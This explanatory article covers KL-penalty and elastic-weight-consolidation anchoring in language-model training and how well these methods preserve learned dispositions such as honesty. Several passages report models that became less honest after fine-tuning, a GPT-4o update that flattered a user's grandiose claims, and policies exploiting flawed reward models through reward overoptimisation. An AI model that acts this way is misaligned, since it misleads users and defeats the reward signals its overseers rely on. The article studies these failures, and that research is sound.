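# Soft anchoring of learned values: KL penalties, elastic weight consolidation and related methods

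## Learned values, forgetting, and the choice between freezing and anchoring

Soft anchoring is a family of training methods that keep a machine learning system close to an earlier state of itself while still letting it learn. The developer adds a penalty to the training objective for moving away from that state, and chooses how strong the penalty is. Two penalties are the most common in the literature. One penalizes changes in what the system does, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The other, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes in the parameters, or internal numbers, that matter most to earlier learning. Both began as engineering remedies, but they also bear on the broader problem of how to preserve the values a system learns in early training while leaving room to correct them.

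"Values" here means dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting ignorance. The definition is limited to behaviour because that is what researchers can measure in the experiments.

### Policies, rewards and fine-tuning

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower a measured error (the loss) or raise a measured score. In reinforcement learning, that score is the reward, and the policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is one point when the room is within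 two degrees of the target. Trial and error leads to a policy of heating when the room is cold. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the network itself.

Language models acquire their dispositions in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a network that can continue almost any passage. Fine-tuning trains that network further for a narrower purpose; in supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which responses are better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

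The reward model's score is a proxy reward because it only approximates what people want, and optimising hard against a proxy can go wrong. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's claim to feel like a god and a prophet. Partly for this reason, most RLHF implementations, as of 2026, include a KL penalty toward a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The larger the penalty's coefficient, β, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less freedom the optimiser has to increase reward.

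### An honest assistant learns something new

Suppose early training has made an assistant honest, in the limited sense that it admits when it does not know something. Its developer then fine-tunes it on new tasks, without intending to make it dishonest.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, tested a very similar case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and then gave it questions with no valid answer. The model became markedly less honest. On questions about things that do not exist, it scored about 35 out of 100 on a measure that rises when a model catches unanswerable questions and falls when it raises false alarms. Retraining on examples of when to refuse brought the score to 68.

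Honesty recovered after only 60 updates to the weights, which seems too few to rebuild a lost ability from scratch. Shi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the original model's internal activity to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and the same classifiers still worked on the fine-tuned model. They conclude that the fine-tuned model still knew its own limits but had become worse at expressing that knowledge. However, the classifiers show only that the information was still present, and the model may no longer have been using it.

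Reward training can produce a similar split. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's explicit claims followed the facts in front of it, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction cut the figure from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same facts suggested that it could still identify them but had become less likely to report them accurately.

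How much honesty survives also depends on the new data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that making 1% of otherwise ordinary fine-tuning data misaligned was enough to lower honesty by more than 20%. Capability scores held up, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop. In one comparison, a model fine-tuned with 2% misaligned data was about 10% less honest than the model with no fine-tuning, but about 40% less honest than one fine-tuned on clean data alone. Clean fine-tuning must therefore have raised the honesty score in that setting, whereas it lowered it with HotpotQA. Later training does not always erode a disposition, and a single before-and-after comparison can mislead.

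### Forgetting and its opposite

The extreme form of such erosion is catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which introduced EWC, attributes it to shared weights. The same weights serve many tasks, so training on task B changes weights that task A depends on, and the objective for B does not penalize the damage. Training on both tasks at once avoids the problem because the weights then have to suit both. But this requires storing and replaying the old data, which grows with the number of tasks. A developer who fine-tunes another company's model may also never have had the data that made it honest.

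By this standard the honest assistant is a mild case, because erasure would not reverse in 60 updates. But a suppressed disposition and an erased one can look alike from the outside.

Too much stability can also be a problem. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe a continuum with catastrophic forgetting at one end and entrenchment at the other. In entrenchment, early learning becomes so fixed that later learning can hardly alter it. In some simulated networks, items introduced early produced fewer errors at the end of training than items introduced late, even when the network had been trained on both equally often. One proposed cause is the S-shaped response curve of the units in these older networks. The correction passed back through a unit was proportional to the slope of the curve, so near the flat ends a unit could be completely wrong and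 still transmit almost no correction. When Mermillod and colleagues added a small constant to the slope, the advantage of early items disappeared, although an earlier study had found that it remained after the same change.

Entrenchment matters if the assistant's early training contained a mistake. For example, the assistant might have learned to claim not to know the answer whenever a question mentioned medicine. A method that preserves its honesty perfectly may preserve that error just as well.

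Some forgetting may even be necessary. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) gives the example of the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory that stores patterns in the connections between its units. The network can hold about 0.138 random patterns per unit. Beyond that limit it can no longer recall any of them, and one remedy is to let old patterns fade so that it never reaches the limit. Modern language models are very different systems, but they also have to store new learning in the same finite set of connections as the old.

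### No protection, freezing and anchoring

A developer who wants to keep the assistant honest can do nothing, lock something in place, or charge for change.

How much a model forgets when trained without an anchor depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that, at similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of what the model could already do. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own outputs tends to reach solutions close to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. Lambert describes a street-navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues, who changed the form of the directions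 between training and testing. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%. To show that an anchor preserved a disposition, an experiment therefore needs a comparison run with the same training method and no anchor.

Hard freezing turns off learning for some weights or part of the system. Progressive neural networks, reviewed in McCaffary's *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), leave the first task's network unchanged and train an additional network for each later task, with connections that let the new network draw on the old. This prevents forgetting, but the system grows with every task.

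Brains do something comparable when a sensitive period closes. Carulli and Verhaagen (2021), in *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, describe how the two eyes compete for territory in the visual cortex early in life. If a cataract or a squint weakens the signal from one eye and isn't treated before the period ends, the loss of acuity is permanent. The period ends partly because perineuronal nets, meshes of molecules around certain neurons, grow and limit further change. They protect whatever connections exist by then, including faulty ones. Fear memories also become harder to erase with age. A young animal that has learned to fear a tone loses the memory after hearing the tone repeatedly without a shock. In an adult, the same treatment only suppresses the fear, which can return.

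*Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement* notes that plasticity continues within narrower limits even after a critical period closes. An enzyme that digests the nets can restore juvenile plasticity in adult animals.

Soft anchoring lets every weight move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare their penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. If the new task pushes on a weight with a steady force *g* and the spring has stiffness *k*, the weight comes to rest where the two forces balance, at a distance *g*/*k* from its old value. Doubling the stiffness halves this distance, but no finite stiffness reduces it to zero.

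Under a graded penalty, therefore, weak or accidental pressure from the new data moves the system only slightly, while strong and consistent pressure moves it further. The stiffness can also differ from weight to weight, which made a large difference in an experiment by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then gave it new versions of the task, each with the pixels rearranged by a fixed shuffle. Without a penalty, the network forgot the first version. With the same stiffness on every weight, it forgot much less but could not learn the second version properly. When the stiffness depended on each weight's importance to the first version, the network remembered the first version and learned the second.

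The advantage of freezing a weight is that its value stays the same through any amount of training, however large *g* becomes, so nobody has to guess how hard future training will push. A penalty cannot guarantee this, because a large enough reward can always outweigh it.

The certainty does not extend to behaviour unless the whole system is frozen, as Shi and colleagues' experiment happens to show. They fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The model became less honest even though the weights that had made it honest had not changed.

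### The evidence from mice

The idea of protecting weights according to their importance came from neuroscience. Excitatory connections in the cortex mostly end on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on the receiving neuron, and a larger spine generally means a stronger connection. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite findings that learning a skill enlarges some of a mouse's spines, that the enlarged spines persist while the animal learns other things, and that erasing them removes the skill.

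The evidence for persistence supports the summary a little loosely. In *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories* (2009), Yang, Pan and Gan trained mice to stay on an accelerating rotating rod and counted new spines, but did not measure enlarged ones. Most of the new spines disappeared within two weeks. Two of 42 remained after three months, a very small sample from which to infer lifelong storage, though the researchers supported the inference with a statistical model of spine survival. Across animals, the share of early new spines that remained after a week correlated closely with performance (r = 0.93). Mice trained at one month of age also kept the skill at four months, despite having lost about 30% of the spines they had at one month.

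Evidence that the spines are necessary came later. *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (the 2015 erasure study) introduced a light-sensitive probe that attaches to recently strengthened spines and shrinks them. According to the University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain*, mice learned a motor task, and the researchers then reversed the improvement by shining blue laser light on the motor cortex. When they instead shrank spines that a different motor task had strengthened in the same region, the skill was unharmed.

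Different skills share some spines, however. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* found that more than half of the spines strengthened by a balance-beam task had not been strengthened earlier by the rotating rod, which leaves room for considerable overlap. Similarly, weight anchoring works best when the new task can rely on weights that the old disposition does not need, and it has to compromise where both need the same weights. The mouse findings make the strategy plausible, but they cannot show that a particular formula for importance picks out the right weights in an artificial network.

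### Three questions for every method

An anchoring method should first be judged by how much of the disposition it retains, and research on continual learning has standard measures for this. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* defines forgetting on an old task as the best earlier score minus the current one, averages this over all old tasks, and defines stability as one minus that average. An assistant whose honesty score fell from 0.80 to 0.60 would have a forgetting of 0.20 and a stability of 0.80. Plasticity is the score the model reaches on the new task divided by the number of passes through the data it needs to reach it. High retention means little without a measure of plasticity, because a model can retain everything by learning nothing new.

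Another consideration is how hard it is to correct a disposition that turned out to be wrong or incomplete. Correcting it through later training takes examples and updates, and can also make the model worse in other ways. When Shi and colleagues retrained their model to be honest again, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.65% to 27.05%. Lambert observes that models that have already had extensive post-training can be much harder to change, for instance when a developer wants to stop them refusing harmless requests, and that it is often better to start again from the pretrained model.

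In the spring picture, removing the penalty takes the spring off while the new task is still pushing, so the weight moves toward where that task would have taken it without the penalty. A disposition might still survive if training under the penalty had found a solution that suits both the old behaviour and the new task, because little force would then remain. This matters in practice because much fine-tuning today starts from released models that have already been through RLHF, and whoever fine-tunes them can leave the penalty out.

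## The KL penalty toward a reference policy

The KL penalty compares only the outputs of a policy with those of its frozen reference. The weights can change by any amount, as long as the probabilities of the responses stay about the same.

### Measuring the departure

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence of P from Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

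where the sum runs over every outcome x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take the honest assistant again, and a question it cannot answer. Suppose the reference policy admits ignorance (behaviour A) 99% of the time and guesses (behaviour B) 1% of the time, and later training has produced a policy that does each half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is

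0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats.

Nearly all of it comes from B, which the new policy produces fifty times as often as the reference did. Swapping the two distributions changes the answer:

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.68 − 0.04 ≈ 0.64 nats.

KL is asymmetric, so it is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners often call it one. The usual penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL, which puts the new policy first. The forward KL puts the reference first.

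### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, training with the penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy being trained, y is a response sampled from it, r(y) is the reward and π_ref is the reference policy. Only the ratio of reward to β affects the result, so doubling every reward is the same as halving β. A β of 0.1 therefore says little about the strength of an anchor until one knows the scale of the rewards.

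The best possible policy has a simple form, which Lambert derives as follows. Dividing J by −β turns the problem into minimising the average, over the policy's own responses, of

log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β.

The last two terms are the negative logarithm of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). These products would form a probability distribution if they summed to one, so let Z be their sum and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

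Substituting this back gives J(π) = β log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which is obtained by multiplying the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

At the optimum, two responses to the same prompt with the same reward therefore have the same relative odds as under the reference policy. So the optimal policy preserves any disposition that does not affect the reward, at least on the training prompts.

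Real training only approximates this. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) estimated the optimum for a small model with a known reward. After two million sampled responses, the trained policy was still well short of it, although longer training closed most of the gap. A network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing the probabilities for one prompt affects others.

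### Where the anchor gives way

Now suppose the reward favours guessing by 1, perhaps because raters liked confident answers. Under the reference policy, the odds of B are 1 to 99. The optimal policy multiplies these odds by exp(1/β).

At β = 0.5 the multiplier is about 7.4 and B ends at 7%, so the assistant still nearly always admits ignorance. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000 and B ends at 99.6%. The two behaviours are equally likely when exp(1/β) equals 99, which happens at β = 1/ln 99, or about 0.22.

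More generally, the reference behaviour stops being the more likely one when the reward gap exceeds β times the log odds in its favour. At β = 0.1, the threshold in this example is a gap of 0.46. B's share rises from 10% at a gap of 0.24 to 90% at 0.68. Under a KL penalty, then, a strong disposition barely changes while the reward gap is small and then changes fairly abruptly near the threshold, whereas the spring picture suggested movement in proportion to the force.

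The reward gap needed to overturn a disposition grows only with the logarithm of the disposition's original strength. If the reference admitted ignorance 99.99% of the time, guessing would start out about a hundred times rarer, but the gap needed would only double, to 0.92. The same threshold applies to a disposition that ought to change, such as a false claim of ignorance about medicine, where the reward for the right answer has to exceed it.

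If the reference policy gives a behaviour zero probability, no finite reward can make it appear while β is above zero, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by a finite number. Strict zeros are rare in language models, which give at least a tiny probability to almost every response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the converse, that the optimum gives every action some probability if the reference does, as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is weak in practice because that probability can be tiny. At β = 0.05, the honest answer in the example keeps a probability of about two in ten million.

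Sampling often limits very rare behaviours more than the penalty does. At β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward advantage of only about 2.1 to become more likely than the alternatives. But training can reinforce only what the policy produces, and two million samples would probably not include that response unless training on other responses made it more common. *SAGE* (2026) describes a related problem in training on questions with checkable answers, where correct but unusual lines of reasoning remain neglected because the optimum multiplies the reference probabilities.

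### The reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) proposes treating the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In the paper's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

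Early dispositions work like prior beliefs, and β determines how much evidence one point of reward provides. At β = 0.5, a point counts as evidence of 7.4 to 1, which is too little to overturn a prior of 99 to 1. At β = 0.1, it counts as evidence of 22,000 to 1. As in Bayesian statistics, a prior of zero stays at zero however strong the evidence is.

The reading also explains why a penalty would help even with a perfect reward. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, because any other response lowers the average. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that neither an accurate reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, partly because some methods that minimise a divergence without maximising a reward also work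 well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the objective, but argues that the penalty only works against the collapse and needs careful tuning, and that dividing each outcome's reward by its probability is a better remedy.

The equivalence is exact for the objective, but it is less clear how well it describes trained models. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also does not explain the observation that reward during RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the KL. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result carries over when developers limit KL by stopping training early instead of adding a penalty. Treating the reward as evidence also does not make it reliable, since an inaccurate reward model shifts the policy as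 far as an accurate one that gives the same scores.

### One training step

Computing the exact KL would mean summing over every possible response, which is intractable, so in practice trainers estimate it from samples, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains. In a typical step, the policy generates a response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. The policy and the frozen reference then both process the same tokens, and each assigns a log-probability to every token. The trainer takes the difference for each token. Added up over the response, these differences give a one-sample estimate of the reverse KL, and the trainer subtracts β times the total from the score:

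R(y) = r(y) − β · [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)].

An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then raises the probability of responses whose adjusted reward was better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty in PPO for RLHF as applied at each token. PPO also clips each update to limit how much the policy changes in one step. The clipping compares the policy with its most recent version, so it does not keep the policy near its starting point.

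For the assistant that guesses half the time, the direction of the update depends on β. At β = 0.1, the adjusted reward is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 for a guess and 0 + 0.07 = 0.07 for an honest answer, so the update makes guessing even more common. At β = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 1 − 1.96 = −0.96 and 0.34, so the update makes honest answers more common. At the optimal policy, both behaviours have the same adjusted reward, and the update no longer favours either one.

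The honest answer earned a bonus because the policy had become less likely than the reference to give it. A single sample's log-ratio can be negative, even though the true divergence cannot. Many training libraries use an estimator called k3, which computes π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π) for each sample. It has the same average as the plain log-ratio (k1) but is never negative. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses k1 instead because its method needs the penalty's sign to work out which tokens helped and which hurt.

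### Why the direction matters

The reverse KL is large mainly when the new policy does things the reference rarely did, while the forward KL is large mainly when the policy stops doing things the reference did. The difference is largest for occasional behaviours. Suppose the reference adds a warning to 5% of its responses to some prompt, and the new policy never does but is otherwise unchanged. The reverse KL is ln(1/0.95), about 0.05 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for dropping the warning is equivalent to only 0.005 of reward. The forward KL is infinite. If the policy instead drops a behaviour that the reference shows 99% of the time, the reverse KL is 4.6 nats, so the usual reverse KL penalty preserves dominant dispositions much better than occasional ones.

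*ARMOR* (2026) found a matching pattern in training runs. Raising β cut the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. A model could concentrate on a few shortcuts already present in the reference policy and lose its other ways of reasoning while incurring only a small penalty.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the optimum for both directions when responses fall into two classes whose rewards differ by 1. If q is the reference probability of B, its final probability under a forward penalty is

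[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2.

With q = 1%, the two penalties give these results:

| β | Final share of B, reverse KL | Final share of B, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 51% |
| 0.22 | 49% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.99998% | 95% |

As β falls, B's share rises much earlier under the forward penalty, but A also keeps some of its share for longer. A's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse penalty. The rule about zero probabilities applies only to the reverse penalty. Setting q to zero in the forward formula leaves B with a share of 1 − β (for β below 1), so a forward penalty allows a behaviour that the reference never showed, provided that training samples it.

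*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that in reinforcement learning, the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target. It therefore argues that the labels textbooks often use, "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL, are too simple for this setting. With a weak penalty, both directions can concentrate probability, as the lower rows of both columns in the table show.

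Experiments on retention favour the forward direction, with some reservations. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained three small Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. It scored retained mathematical ability on a scale where 0 is the result without a penalty and 100 is the result before chat training. With a forward penalty, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 71, 73 and 45. With a reverse penalty they scored 68, 26 and −340, so the largest model ended up worse at mathematics than with no penalty. The −340 may exaggerate the damage, because if the unpenalised model had forgotten little, even a modest further loss would give a very negative score. A forward penalty also needs samples from the reference, so it partly rehearses the old model's answers, which may explain some of its advantage.

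*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that the reverse penalty worked better for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's outputs more varied than the task required. The comparison measured performance on the new task, so it does not conflict with the retention result.

A second result looks like a contradiction but has a different explanation: what a divergence preserves depends on its target distribution as well as its direction. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) studied a model that mixes an old behaviour and a new one. They proved that minimising forward KL on new data alone drives the share of the old behaviour to zero, while minimising reverse KL toward a target that includes the old behaviour preserves it. In the forward case, as in supervised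 fine-tuning, the new data contain none of the old behaviour, so keeping it only adds to the loss. A forward KL penalty toward the reference policy protects the old behaviour because its target includes that behaviour.

For very small weight changes, the two directions of the KL divergence are nearly equal. Both are approximately a quadratic function of those changes, with coefficients given by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the output probabilities. This quadratic form connects the KL penalty to EWC.

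### Origins

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory from the 2000s in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to pretrained networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on melodies, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and used reinforcement learning to teach a second copy some rules of music theory. Earlier methods let reward training overwrite what a network had learned from data, which is risky when the reward captures only part of what makes a melody good. Listeners rated the second copy's melodies as more pleasing than the original network's. The method also raised the share of valid molecules produced by a network that generates chemical structures.

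Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to the training of language models on human preferences. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise articles. The penalty kept the outputs varied and kept the policy within the range where the reward model was reliable. It was also part of the definition of the style tasks, because raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the reward did not measure.

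Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different KL values, so some experiments used a target KL and adjusted β to reach it. At each step, β rose if the measured KL was too high and fell if it was too low, by at most 2%. The target for the cheerful style was 10 nats over a 24-token continuation. At that target, a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, which averages to a factor of about 1.5 per token.

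### Who still uses the penalty

The penalty is still common in training on learned preferences. According to He and colleagues, it both preserves what the reference policy has learned and limits the exploitation of errors in the reward model. Their method splits the penalty between the initial model and the current policy, because staying close to both under separate constraints becomes increasingly restrictive as the two drift apart. In a test on helpfulness, adding the split penalty to PPO raised the share of responses judged better than the initial model's from 81% to 88%, and to 90% when they also kept PPO's clipping.

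Some recent work with learned rewards omits the KL penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust the reward to allow for possible errors and add no explicit KL penalty. They argue that a penalty limits how far training can optimize a flawed reward but doesn't fix the flaw, and that it also suppresses useful improvements. They still measure KL to decide how much error to allow for.

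The larger shift has come in training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Two 2025 recipes dropped the penalty to encourage exploration: DAPO, for training reasoning models, and SimpleTIR, for reasoning with tools. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists several 2026 recipes that also drop it when training agents to use tools. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

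Lambert gives two general reasons for the change. First, checked rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. Second, in long tasks with many steps, the more pressing problem is that the policy being updated differs from the one that generated the samples, partly because generation and training use different software. In TMax, instabilities were absent below 5 turns and grew more frequent beyond 10. Newer recipes therefore limit drift from the policy that produced the samples. This steadies training, but that policy changes as the model trains, so the limit does not anchor early dispositions.

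Some training on checked rewards still uses the penalty. The open-instruct training library uses a fixed β of 0.05, according to Lambert, although one of its public runs on OLMo-2-7B set β to zero and only logged the KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* keeps the penalty for mathematical reasoning and uses it to assign credit to individual tokens. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* applies it only to the relative probabilities of correct responses, so moving probability from wrong answers to right ones is not penalized. In the mathematics-then-chat experiment, this version retained about as much mathematics as the full forward penalty and scored higher on chat at all three sizes. It requires a way to tell which old responses were correct, which is easier to supply for mathematics than for honesty.

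The case for dropping the penalty mostly concerns the second of the two purposes that He and colleagues describe. A checked reward leaves fewer errors to exploit, but a test of whether code runs does not measure whether the model still admits ignorance, and without a penalty nothing in the objective protects that disposition. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point even without the penalty, but developers cannot strengthen this tendency when a disposition starts to weaken, as they could by raising β.

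## Why staying close in KL does not guarantee good behaviour

A developer can raise β until the policy stays within any chosen KL of its reference, but a policy can behave badly without moving far. The reward may contain errors that a small departure is enough to exploit. The reference may also imperfectly imitate the people it learned from, so a policy that stays close to it may still do things those people never would.

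### Training on a flawed reward

Researchers need a measure of true quality to find out when optimising a proxy reward starts to do harm, but collecting human judgements throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

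The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If *d* is the square root of the KL between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

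where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If the formula holds that far, it is back at its starting level at *e* times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Simple noise in the proxy would not produce the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, selecting responses with higher proxy scores raises the gold score by half a point for every point of proxy.

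Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one and varied its strength, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but the same gold score as runs without the penalty. The penalty only made the runs settle at a smaller KL, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early.

Stopping early still helps, because a run that ends near the peak is better than one that goes far past it. But a developer without a gold model has to guess where the peak is, and in this experiment the penalty did not produce better policies during training. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's clipping, which also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty. The experiment measured the quality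 of responses, not how well the penalty preserved particular dispositions.

KL was also a poor measure of how much a method had optimised. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 responses and about 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL both to reach its peak and to go past it. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and raise the KL only slightly. A limit of 10 nats therefore permits very different amounts of behavioural change, depending on how the policy changes.

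Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that have the anchor built in. Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using a loss derived from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as β decreased and the anchor loosened, though the largest model trained with one of them, IPO, showed little or no decline. Runs with a loose anchor often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

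Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the change in each model's probabilities could be predicted from response length, and found that length predicted more of it when the anchor was tighter. They suggest that a model that can change only slightly relies on the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad ones. A model can therefore stay close to the original in KL and still learn to rely on a crude feature such as length.

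### Collapse with a correct reward

Training can still go wrong with rewards that a program can check, even though these remove the reward model's errors. In *ARMOR*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without a penalty until its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint with penalties of different strengths, using the checkpoint as the reference.

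Without a penalty, accuracy on AIME began to fall immediately, although the reward on the training problems kept rising. A penalty with β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 delayed the fall but did not prevent it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with β at 0.001, the lowest of these values. With β at 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. A value between 0.1 and 1 might protect the model and still let it learn, but the experiment did not test any.

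*ARMOR* gives a different explanation for each end of the range. A weak reverse KL penalty barely discourages the policy from abandoning ways of reasoning that the reference used, as the previous section explained. A strong penalty suppresses every departure from the reference, including those that would have improved the model. *ARMOR* proposes replacing the penalty with one correct response from the reference in each group of sampled responses, so that training keeps rewarding the old solutions. This alone stabilised training. Combined with a modified objective and occasional resets of the reference, it raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 40.6% to 45.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

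Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found sudden drops in accuracy across five training recipes and two model families. Two of the recipes penalised divergence from a reference, one with KL and the other with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The researchers trace the drops to a loss of strategies, defined as groups of responses that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. On mathematics problems, these groups corresponded fairly well to recognisable solution methods.

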